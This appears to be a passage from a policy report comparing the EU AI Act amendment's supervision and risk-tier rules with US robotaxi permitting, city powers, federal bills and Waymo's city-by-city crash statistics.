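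The postponement is longer for some systems than the dates suggest. If a vendor starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to that model, even to copies sold in 2029, until its design changes significantly. Employers who use it are exempt from their duties too. Vendors update software often, so many exemptions will be short, but that depends on what officials consider a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

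The amendment also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and over AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose fines, along with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. If a national authority suspects a breach by one of these companies, it must ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

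In the hiring example, if OpenAI sold a ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If a Munich vendor built the same tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, the German authority would supervise the vendor. The German authority would supervise the Munich employer in both cases. OpenAI and the vendor would have different supervisors for identical products because OpenAI owns the model and the vendor doesn't.

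The AI Office is better placed than national authorities to supervise companies that sell both a model and the products built on it. These companies are few, large and active in every member state, and a national authority would struggle to test their models. National authorities keep the areas where specialist inspectors already work, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, banks, police, border control and courts. The arrangement also means that a small country's regulator doesn't have to lead against the world's largest technology companies, which was the main risk exposed by the data protection record. However, it creates dependence on one office. The amendment requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget.

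### Do general-purpose systems defeat the tiers?

A critic could still argue that use-based tiers are already out of date, because the high-risk test depends on what the vendor intends a system for, and a general assistant is meant for almost anything. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warned that the Act's assumption of one "intended purpose" for each use might not always hold.

Suppose a recruiter in Munich pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The vendor sold the chatbot as a writing assistant, so it was not high-risk when the employer bought it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes over the vendor's duties, so the employer would have to document and test a model it didn't build. The vendor would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning the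 chatbot into a high-risk system. Most vendors will surely prohibit this in their terms. The employer could then comply only by no longer using the chatbot to screen applicants, and the authorities would probably never find out if it continued.

This is a serious gap in enforcement, but a rule that ignored use would not close it. Such a rule would impose either strict duties on the chatbot for everyone, including people who use it for recipes, or light duties even when a recruiter uses it to choose whom to hire. The recruiter's conduct creates the harm, and ordinary discrimination law already covers it.

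Many products built on general-purpose models also have a recognisable use. Of 111 generative AI start-ups that the institute could classify, about 13 percent were high-risk, 59 percent had only disclosure duties and 28 percent were low-risk. The sample consists of companies that sell something specific, so it understates how hard it is to classify general assistants and, even more so, agents that carry out whatever task a user sets.

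The objection holds for dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whether its maker sells it for coding or for customer service. For such dangers, the Act relies on its duties for models instead of its tiers, and the Commission has begun to use those duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents their models caused, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter the same month, researchers and civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

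The new ban on fake nude images suggests a way to narrow the gap for general assistants. It covers systems designed to make such images and any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can't avoid the ban by declaring another purpose, and may have to filter the training data or train the model to refuse. Lawmakers could write the same test for hiring, so that the vendor of a chatbot that readily ranks job applicants would have to make it refuse or meet the high-risk duties. The tiers would still depend on use, but the vendor would no longer decide which use counts.

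## Robotaxi permits: who decides, and where companies went

A robotaxi, unlike a chatbot, has one obvious use, so officials don't have to argue about which tier it belongs to. The American dispute is mostly over which government decides whether the cars may run on a given street. Robotaxis are also a fairly direct test of regulatory arbitrage, because a company has to choose particular cities and its choices are public.

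### The car, the driver and the street

American law has long divided road safety between the federal government and the states. The federal government sets standards for how manufacturers build vehicles. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws and decide how much insurance owners must carry. An automated car doesn't fit this division, because its driver is part of the vehicle.

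Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate them and order recalls afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out that the federal standards mostly assume a human driver. They cover things like brakes and airbags, but none tests whether software can drive. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company and a sister company of Google, has mostly used ordinary Jaguars that already meet the standards, so it has not needed federal permission to carry passengers in them.

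On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted Amazon's Zoox from some of its standards, which lets the company run 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels or pedals for two years under closer oversight, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Five weeks later, Tesla launched its own car without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, in Austin, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Techdirt reported the following week that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for skipping the exemption process.

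Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, wherever they happen. The requirement covered 114 companies in mid-2025, according to ITS America's *AV Policy Framework* (2025). Otherwise, the states decide whether a driverless car is good enough to carry passengers.

Many cities have no say over robotaxis. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, describes three situations. Florida and Texas forbid their cities to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or service. California issues the permits itself, which displaces any city permit. Washington State and Illinois had not decided whether to give their cities some power when the guide appeared. According to Pickar's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026), more than 16 states have overridden city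 rules, and in July 2026 none of the twelve American cities with robotaxis could regulate the service.

### What a company needs before its first paid ride

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, meaning ordinary use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company can't charge for rides in a test vehicle.

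Far fewer companies hold the later permits. In June 2024, about 35 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three had a DMV deployment permit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024). Only Waymo had the CPUC's full permission for driverless service. Waymo received its permit to test without a driver in October 2018 but could not charge the public for driverless rides until August 2023, nearly five years later. How much of that delay came from regulators is unclear, because the software was also improving. Later steps went faster, with CPUC staff taking about six weeks in early 2024 to approve Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

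Companies don't always get the two approvals at the same time. The City of Sacramento told residents in November 2025 that Waymo had the DMV's authorisation there but was still waiting for the CPUC's.

Arizona requires much less. Under executive orders from 2015 and 2018 and a 2021 law, a company files a statement that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic laws, and will come to a safe stop if the system fails. The company also gives the police a plan for dealing with the cars. To charge fares, it needs the same kind of permit as any ride-hailing company. Arizona granted Tesla one in November 2025 within days of its application.

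Texas used to require even less. A 2017 law allowed any automated car on the road if it was insured and registered, carried a recording device and could obey traffic laws. In 2025 the legislature required companies running driverless commercial vehicles to have authorisation from the state DMV, starting in late May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes the new rules as covering licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight.

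Oregon and Minnesota have no settled law on driverless cars. Their statutes don't mention them, so companies and cities can dispute whether they are legal. Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* reported in December 2025 that Waymo was seeking "legal clarity" before it launched in Minnesota, while members of the Minneapolis city council wanted to require a human driver. A bill to let robotaxi companies operate in Oregon failed in the state legislature in 2026.

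| | California | Arizona | Texas, since May 2026 | Oregon and Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DMV, then CPUC | The company certifies its cars; the state issues a ride-hailing permit | State DMV | Unsettled |
| Main documents | Test results, certification that the car can obey traffic law in its operating area, $5 million of insurance, passenger safety plan | Statement about the cars, plan for police | Statement about the cars, plan for emergency crews | No settled state list |
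| Time | Nearly five years for Waymo's first city; about six weeks of CPUC review for an expansion | Days for Tesla's ride-hailing permit | Too new for a typical figure | Depends on the legislature |
| Regular reports | Trip data to the CPUC; safety data to the DMV | Mainly federal crash reports | Changes to what the company filed, and federal crash reports | Mainly federal crash reports |
| Grounds for suspension | Unsafe cars, or misleading the DMV | Public safety, as with Uber in 2018 | Cars that endanger the public | No state permit to suspend |

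In California, a company with a testing permit had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days and report each year the times its system had disengaged. Those duties ended when the company got a deployment permit, even though it was then starting to carry more people. According to the committee's analysis, San Francisco learned of stalled robotaxis only from emergency calls and social media. The DMV updated its reporting rules in April 2026.

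Texas's change fits poorly with the race-to-the-bottom theory. The state had some of the lightest rules in the country and had attracted several companies, then made its rules stricter. But those companies had already invested in Texas, and the new duties were mild, so legislators took little risk of driving them away.

### Did weaker rules draw the companies in?

Choosing a location is arbitrage only if weaker rules change the choice. A company that goes to Phoenix for its dry weather and wide roads isn't engaging in arbitrage, even if the rules there are light. Uber, Cruise and Tesla are the usual examples, but the evidence from them is mixed.

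Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without a testing permit. California's rules covered cars that could drive without a person actively monitoring them, and Uber argued that its cars were exempt because an employee always sat ready to take over. The DMV disagreed and cancelled the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company.

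The rules clearly caused that move. But the permit Uber refused cost $150, and the DMV had said it could issue one within 72 hours of a complete application. About twenty other companies already had one. Refusing it mainly let Uber avoid disclosure, since permit holders had to report crashes and the times a person took control, and the state published the reports. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and resumed small-scale testing there while building up a much larger programme in Arizona.

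On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The board mainly blamed the employee's inattention, but also listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

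The move put Uber's testing under weaker oversight, and critics often describe it as regulatory arbitrage that led to Herzberg's death. It is much less clear that California's rules would have saved her. They required a company to describe how it trained its test drivers, but no official would have checked whether those drivers watched the road. Arizona also reacted quickly. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber stopped its tests in every other city too.

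Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, had a reason to do what Uber had done. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to the Assembly committee, Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended before the dragging. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

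Cruise was also operating in Texas and Arizona, and neither state had suspended it, so it could have moved its cars there if it simply wanted the weakest regulator. Instead, two days after California's decision, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every state, and it soon recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It started again in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, with people at the wheel, then in Dallas and Houston, and it returned to California's roads only that autumn. That order looks a little like arbitrage, although California had never suspended Cruise's permit to test with human drivers, so it could legally have restarted there too. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

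In effect, one state's decision shut down Cruise's service in several others. Cruise used the same software everywhere, so a fault in San Francisco was also present in Austin, and federal investigators and the public knew about it. The result resembled the California effect, in which companies follow California's rules nationwide to avoid the cost of making separate versions, though here the cause was probably lost trust.

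Tesla's case is the hardest to judge. On 22 June 2025 it began offering paid rides in Austin to invited customers in a few Model Y cars, with an employee in the front passenger seat and nobody at the wheel. Texas required no permit then. A group of Democratic legislators had asked Tesla to wait until September, when the new state law would take effect, but it went ahead. The next month, Tesla opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area using the same model, but with a person in the driver's seat, because it lacked the permits for anything more.

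Texas's light rules may not be why Tesla started in Austin, since its headquarters and a large factory are there. But they very probably determined how soon Tesla took the driver out of the seat. Its Bay Area service used the same model of car in the same season, and differed from the Austin service in the way that the two states' rules did.

Other companies are also pursuing markets with strict rules. Uber plans a robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area and then Houston, according to *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026). If light rules were decisive, Houston would come first. Waymo has been trying to enter Washington, D.C., and New York, where the law still required a human operator when Axios surveyed the company's plans. Waymo responded by lobbying for new laws and hiring a new head of public policy, who had run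 Uber's political campaigns during Uber's early growth.

Permits therefore seem to delay companies more than they drive them away, because big, dense cities have the passengers. Outright bans keep companies out only until the law changes. But this evidence comes from a few very rich companies. Waymo could afford to wait nearly five years in California. A start-up that couldn't might have gone to Texas or never started, and permit records don't include companies that never applied.

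### Cities ask for a say

San Francisco has had robotaxis longer than almost any other city but has little control over them. Its officials opposed Waymo's commercial permit in 2023, and its fire department logged dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the service anyway, and the city attorney sued to overturn the decision. In 2024 the commission upheld Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and San Mateo County over local protests, as Government Technology's *California Approves Waymo's Expansion Beyond San Francisco* describes. David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor, complained that the county had "not heard a peep from Waymo" about its plans. He wanted local powers partly to make the company negotiate.

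A bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, SB 915, would have let cities of at least 250,000 people cap the number of robotaxis, limit their hours, set maximum fares and fine companies for traffic violations, but not ban the cars. The staff of the Assembly's transportation committee accepted that concerns about the state agencies' record were legitimate, but rejected the bill's remedy almost entirely.

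The staff's arguments were mostly about taxis. Cities used to cap taxi fares because a passenger in the street couldn't compare prices, but an app shows the price before the ride. A cap on vehicles applies even where there is no congestion, and can push drivers into the busiest districts, where passengers are easiest to find. The staff thought charging for driving on crowded roads would work better. They also feared that cities free to set their own fines would write tickets to raise money. These are good objections to city fare controls, but they have less force against the bill's provision for sharing data with cities, which the staff also wanted to delete. Cortese withdrew the bill once the committee wanted to remove local control from it.

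In the industry's main reply, Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the bill might have forced companies to follow different rules even in adjacent cities. The association's members include Waymo, Uber and Zoox, but not Tesla (Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, 2026).

Suppose a robotaxi service covers four neighbouring cities of equal size, and one of them bans rides at night. If passengers are equally likely to start and finish in any of the four, 7 of every 16 night trips would start or end in that city, so the company loses 44 percent of its night trips because of a rule in a quarter of its territory. Most trips are short, so the real loss would be smaller. If only one trip in four crosses a city boundary, the loss is 31 percent. The loss beyond 25 percent falls on passengers who live in the other three cities, and this spillover is a fair argument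 against letting each suburb set its own hours.

Cortese's bill partly addressed the problem. A smaller city could regulate only if it bordered a large one that had already done so, and its rules had to be substantially consistent with its neighbour's. Two large neighbours such as Los Angeles and Long Beach could still have adopted different rules. The border argument is also much weaker against a fee or a duty to share data, because neither stops a car at the city line.

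Sacramento tells residents that it has no authority over the cars and that complaints go to the CPUC. A 2015 Tennessee law stops Nashville and other cities in the state from banning a vehicle because it has self-driving technology. Portland has had its own permit rules for automated vehicles since 2018 and is trying to strengthen them. Pickar reports that in July 2026 a council committee discussed fleet caps, limits on where cars load passengers, compulsory data sharing, and fees to retrain drivers who lose their work. One councillor wanted to require a human driver in every vehicle. The committee widely agreed that the city should adopt its rules before the 2027 state legislative session, because it expects a new bill that could override them.

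Washington, D.C., has no state above it, so its plans suggest what a city might do without state limits. The bill before its council would allow driverless service for the first time. The July version would have taxed each mile and divided the money between public transport and a fund for workers. The November revision would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

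Much of what Portland and Washington want concerns jobs, congestion and the bus system's income, and has little to do with whether the cars drive safely. Oates's theorem supports local rules on such matters, and state transport officials have no special expertise in them.

NACTO's guide says most cities can't wait for such powers. It advises them to name one official to deal with the companies, bring in the police and fire departments early, and ask for five kinds of data: the service map, the number of cars, miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and where trips start and end. It says companies are unlikely to hand over all of this unless a permit requires it. It also suggests using zoning, since a city that can't regulate robotaxis may still decide where a company builds its charging depot and can ask for data in return.

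Tempe controls where robotaxis may stop along more than five miles of downtown kerb, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. Austin can't regulate the cars, so it records each problem, sends the details to the company and follows up until it is fixed. Austin's approach depends on the company's goodwill, which is easier to count on while the company is still trying to win over new cities.

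Kerbs, parades and road closures differ from street to street, and a city can set rules for them without anyone rewriting the software. But every city needs robotaxis to recognise a police officer's hand signals, and a company would have to build that ability into all its cars. It probably makes sense for cities to set the first kind of rule and for a single test to cover driving ability, though the United States doesn't yet have such a test.

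### Congress and the missing driving test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a manufacturer to have a "safety case", a document presenting arguments and evidence that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the system's operating area and explain how the car detects pedestrians and emergency vehicles, obeys local traffic laws and stops safely when something fails. NHTSA would write the detailed requirement by September 2027. The manufacturer would write and certify the safety case itself and give it to NHTSA on request.

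The bill would override two kinds of state and city law for companies with a safety case. States couldn't ban these companies from selling their vehicles or introducing them into interstate commerce. They also couldn't require the companies to report serious crashes, because those reports would go to a national database instead. The bill expressly preserves other powers, but the line between what it overrides and what it preserves is less clear than either side suggests. The table gives a reading of the bill as introduced.

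| State or city rule | Likely effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| California's own reports on serious crashes | Overridden |
| California's deployment permit | Unclear, because the bill protects sale and introduction into commerce but doesn't mention operation |
| A city rule requiring a human driver | Unclear for the same reason, though supporters want to override such bans |
| A cap on fleets or a fee per mile | Probably kept if the city can defend it as congestion management |
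| California's $5 million insurance requirement | Kept |
| Traffic laws and fines | Kept |

Eno reads the bill as overriding any rule that forbids deployment. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, thought an earlier draft might still allow rules for vehicles already in use, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). If the bill became law as introduced, courts would probably have to decide whether California could keep its permits.

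Safety groups think the exchange is bad. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit their safety cases to anyone. Brooks (2026) also told Congress that the draft would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. Supporters want a single national standard so companies can expand quickly.

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had written the draft with the Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she predicted an eventual agreement. The bill has not advanced since. In May the full committee voted 48 to 1 to send the House a separate vehicle-safety bill that did not include the SELF DRIVE Act (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026).

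Automated trucks have done better in Congress. The day after that vote, another House committee approved a $580 billion transport bill by 62 to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that it would require manufacturers of automated trucks to show that they are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers, and would confirm that federal rules on truck safety override state ones. The two votes aren't directly comparable, because the transport bill also paid for roads in every member's district. But the difference makes sense, because an automated truck may cross five states in a day, as the trucks in the Iowa case did, while a robotaxi rarely leaves one metropolitan area.

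As of December 2026 neither bill is law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won the House in November, and Rick Larsen, who will probably lead the transport committee, has said the committee won't start from scratch on the transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The truck provisions could therefore survive. Robotaxis would need a new bill or a late addition to the transport bill.

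The administration is meanwhile working on the standards themselves. On 30 July NHTSA announced the A2SCEND consortium, run with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE. It has three years and $5 million to develop performance standards for automated driving, with the stated aim of informing "a single national standard". It had published no standard by early December. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that A2SCEND is no substitute for binding federal rules. Eno notes that the consortium's standards could influence states but couldn't override them.

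A binding NHTSA standard could override parts of state robotaxi permit rules, and might not need a new law. Under the 1966 vehicle-safety law, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states may not enforce a different standard for the same aspect. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). If NHTSA sets a demanding test, states would lose little by giving up their own. If it sets a weak one, companies could use the 1966 law to challenge the parts of California's permits that judge how well a car drives, and California could not apply for a waiver, as it can for emissions rules.

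## Robotaxi crash and service data: how much cities differ

Separate local rules on how a robotaxi drives would make sense if the same car drove well in one city and badly in another. Waymo is the best test case because it runs much the same driving system in several cities. It also appears to be the only company that publishes both its driverless miles and its crashes, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work at Waymo.

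### Injury crashes in five cities

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table covers crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. Rates are per million miles. The crash counts and the 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from Waymo's published miles and rates, using the statistical method it describes.

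| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

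In every city, even the top of Waymo's range is well below the human rate. Human rates differ more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's differ about 1.7-fold. San Francisco has the largest percentage improvement mainly because its human rate is so high, since Waymo's rate there is the same as its average.

If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18 percent of the time. The gap between Los Angeles and Phoenix, taken alone, would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time, but it is the most striking of ten possible pairs, so one gap of that size isn't very surprising.

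Airbag deployments are easier to compare across cities because they don't depend on whether someone reports a minor injury. Waymo's crashes set off an airbag in at least one vehicle 0.23 to 0.32 times per million miles across the five cities, with Los Angeles in the middle. The rates for human drivers range from 1.23 to 2.77. On this evidence, Waymo's system performs about equally well in each city, and the differences between cities are mostly in how people drive.

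Figures for a small city can also change quickly. In Waymo's data, Austin's rate fell by a quarter in three months, from 0.70 injury crashes per million miles through March 2026 to 0.52. The rate fell because the cars drove another 5.3 million miles while the total stayed at 11 injury crashes.

Waymo's website breaks down crash types for all the cities combined. It uses the categories from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

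| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end collisions | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycles | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. A city where drivers follow too closely could therefore have more Waymo injury crashes even if Waymo's cars drive no worse there.

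### How researchers build the human comparison

To calculate a crash rate for human drivers, Waymo takes state records of police-reported crashes, keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and divides by estimates of how far people drove there. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits an ordinary car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

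Two adjustments then raise the human injury rate. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo uses one adjustment to account for them. Without it, Waymo's advantage would fall from 71 to about 58 percent in Phoenix, from 65 to 49 percent in Los Angeles, and from 90 to 85 percent in San Francisco. The correction is reasonable, but it applies one national estimate everywhere, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting rates may vary by place.

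The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose people do 80 percent of a city's driving on quiet streets, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 20 percent on busy streets, where they have 6. The city's human crash rate is then 2.8 per million miles. A robotaxi company does 60 percent of its driving on the busy streets because many of its passengers travel downtown. People driving that same mix of streets would have a rate of 4.4. If the robotaxis have a rate of 2.2, that is 21 percent lower than the citywide human rate but 50 percent lower than the human rate on the same mix of streets.

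Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Depending on the severity of the crash, this raised the human rate by 10 to 47 percent in San Francisco and by 12 to 20 percent in Phoenix's county. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7 percent fall to a 34 percent rise. They could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, where it changed the rate by −2 to +16 percent. Waymo's current figures adjust for place but not for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

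The adjustment can also change as a service grows. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early testing in San Francisco was in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, but after the commercial launch its mix of streets was more than 30 percent riskier than the average. A regulator using only the early miles would have evaluated Waymo on easier driving than its commercial service involved.

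Adjustments of this size hardly affect whether Waymo beats human drivers. In the release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) gives a combined human injury rate of 2.97 before adjusting for place and 3.84 after. A fleet with a rate of 0.7 would be 76 percent below the first and 82 percent below the second. Adjusting for place matters much more when ranking cities or judging a company whose cars are only slightly safer than people.

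Robotaxis also often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly severe crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found injuries in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Among robotaxis carrying passengers, the share with injuries was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain its record. But if cars run empty more in one city than another, perhaps because the depot is far from the passengers, the injury rates will differ for a reason unrelated to safety.

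### An independent study ranks the cities differently

The main independent check is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read company reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases where the car wasn't driving itself, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate.

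IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in each city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. In an October local television report, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, Archer (2026) also said the gap with human drivers was widest in Phoenix. In Waymo's injury figures, however, the gap is widest in San Francisco, which had the third-largest gap in the IIHS study.

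The human crash records explain part of this reversal. California requires police to report crashes to the state only if they caused injuries, as Chen and colleagues note, and some forces report few or none of the others. The IIHS study counted crashes that only damaged property, so it probably understates both the human crash rate in San Francisco and Waymo's advantage there. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also suggests that police reporting may be inconsistent. The state rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because it applies equally in Los Angeles, where the gap was 71 percent. San Francisco police may report fewer minor crashes than Los Angeles police do. The numbers are also small, with only 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the four cities meeting the test.

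Neither the 35 percent figure nor the 90 percent figure is a sound basis for a local rule, because both depend heavily on how often local people report their crashes. A state official who wanted to impose tougher conditions on Waymo in San Francisco could cite the first, and the company could respond with the second.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so the study could include every company that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle. This method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Most of the crashes involved Waymo's cars, so the results are weak evidence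 about its competitors.

### Why one city can't measure deaths

Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with that death rate would average 0.12 deaths over 10 million miles, which gives it an 89 percent chance of causing none. A fleet twice as deadly would still have a 79 percent chance. A city with no robotaxi deaths after 10 million miles would therefore have almost no evidence about whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers would.

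| Fleet | Miles (millions) | Expected deaths at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New company in its first city | 10 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Waymo in Austin | 21.1 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Waymo in Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Waymo in all five cities | 271.3 | 3.3 | 4% |

A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below the national rate for human drivers. Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting that far without a death. These figures are rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, where crashes happen at higher speeds, but they explain why Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

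Serious injuries are more common, but data from a single city can still mislead. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta because it has had none there. Human drivers would have had about two over the same miles, and by chance they would have had none about 15 percent of the time. Across all five cities, Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

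Waymo could reach that conclusion only by combining data from its cities, which requires the same definitions of an injury, a crash and a mile in every city. This is the strongest argument in the crash data for a national reporting standard. It applies even if states keep their own permits, because a state that collected figures in its own format would make decisions harder for itself and everyone else.

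The current federal reporting system has serious gaps. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox. Jang found that companies also fill in the same form differently. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only the "None" entries gives 456 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024, all but one of them Waymo's, and misses 120 others. Whether a car was towed is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow cars that can't restart their software after a minor bump.

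NHTSA also changed its threshold in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report minor damage in some cases where another vehicle hits theirs, but they must still report it when theirs hits another. This makes sense for finding defects, but Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its crashes of all severities with those of human drivers, because no human crash records leave out the same cases. Teoh and colleagues sorted reports by hand and warned that this can't continue as fleets grow.

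Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would fill the most important gap in the data by making companies publish their driverless miles. It would also cover unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act would replace state crash reports with a national database, which would help researchers only if it included miles.

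### Failures that crash records miss

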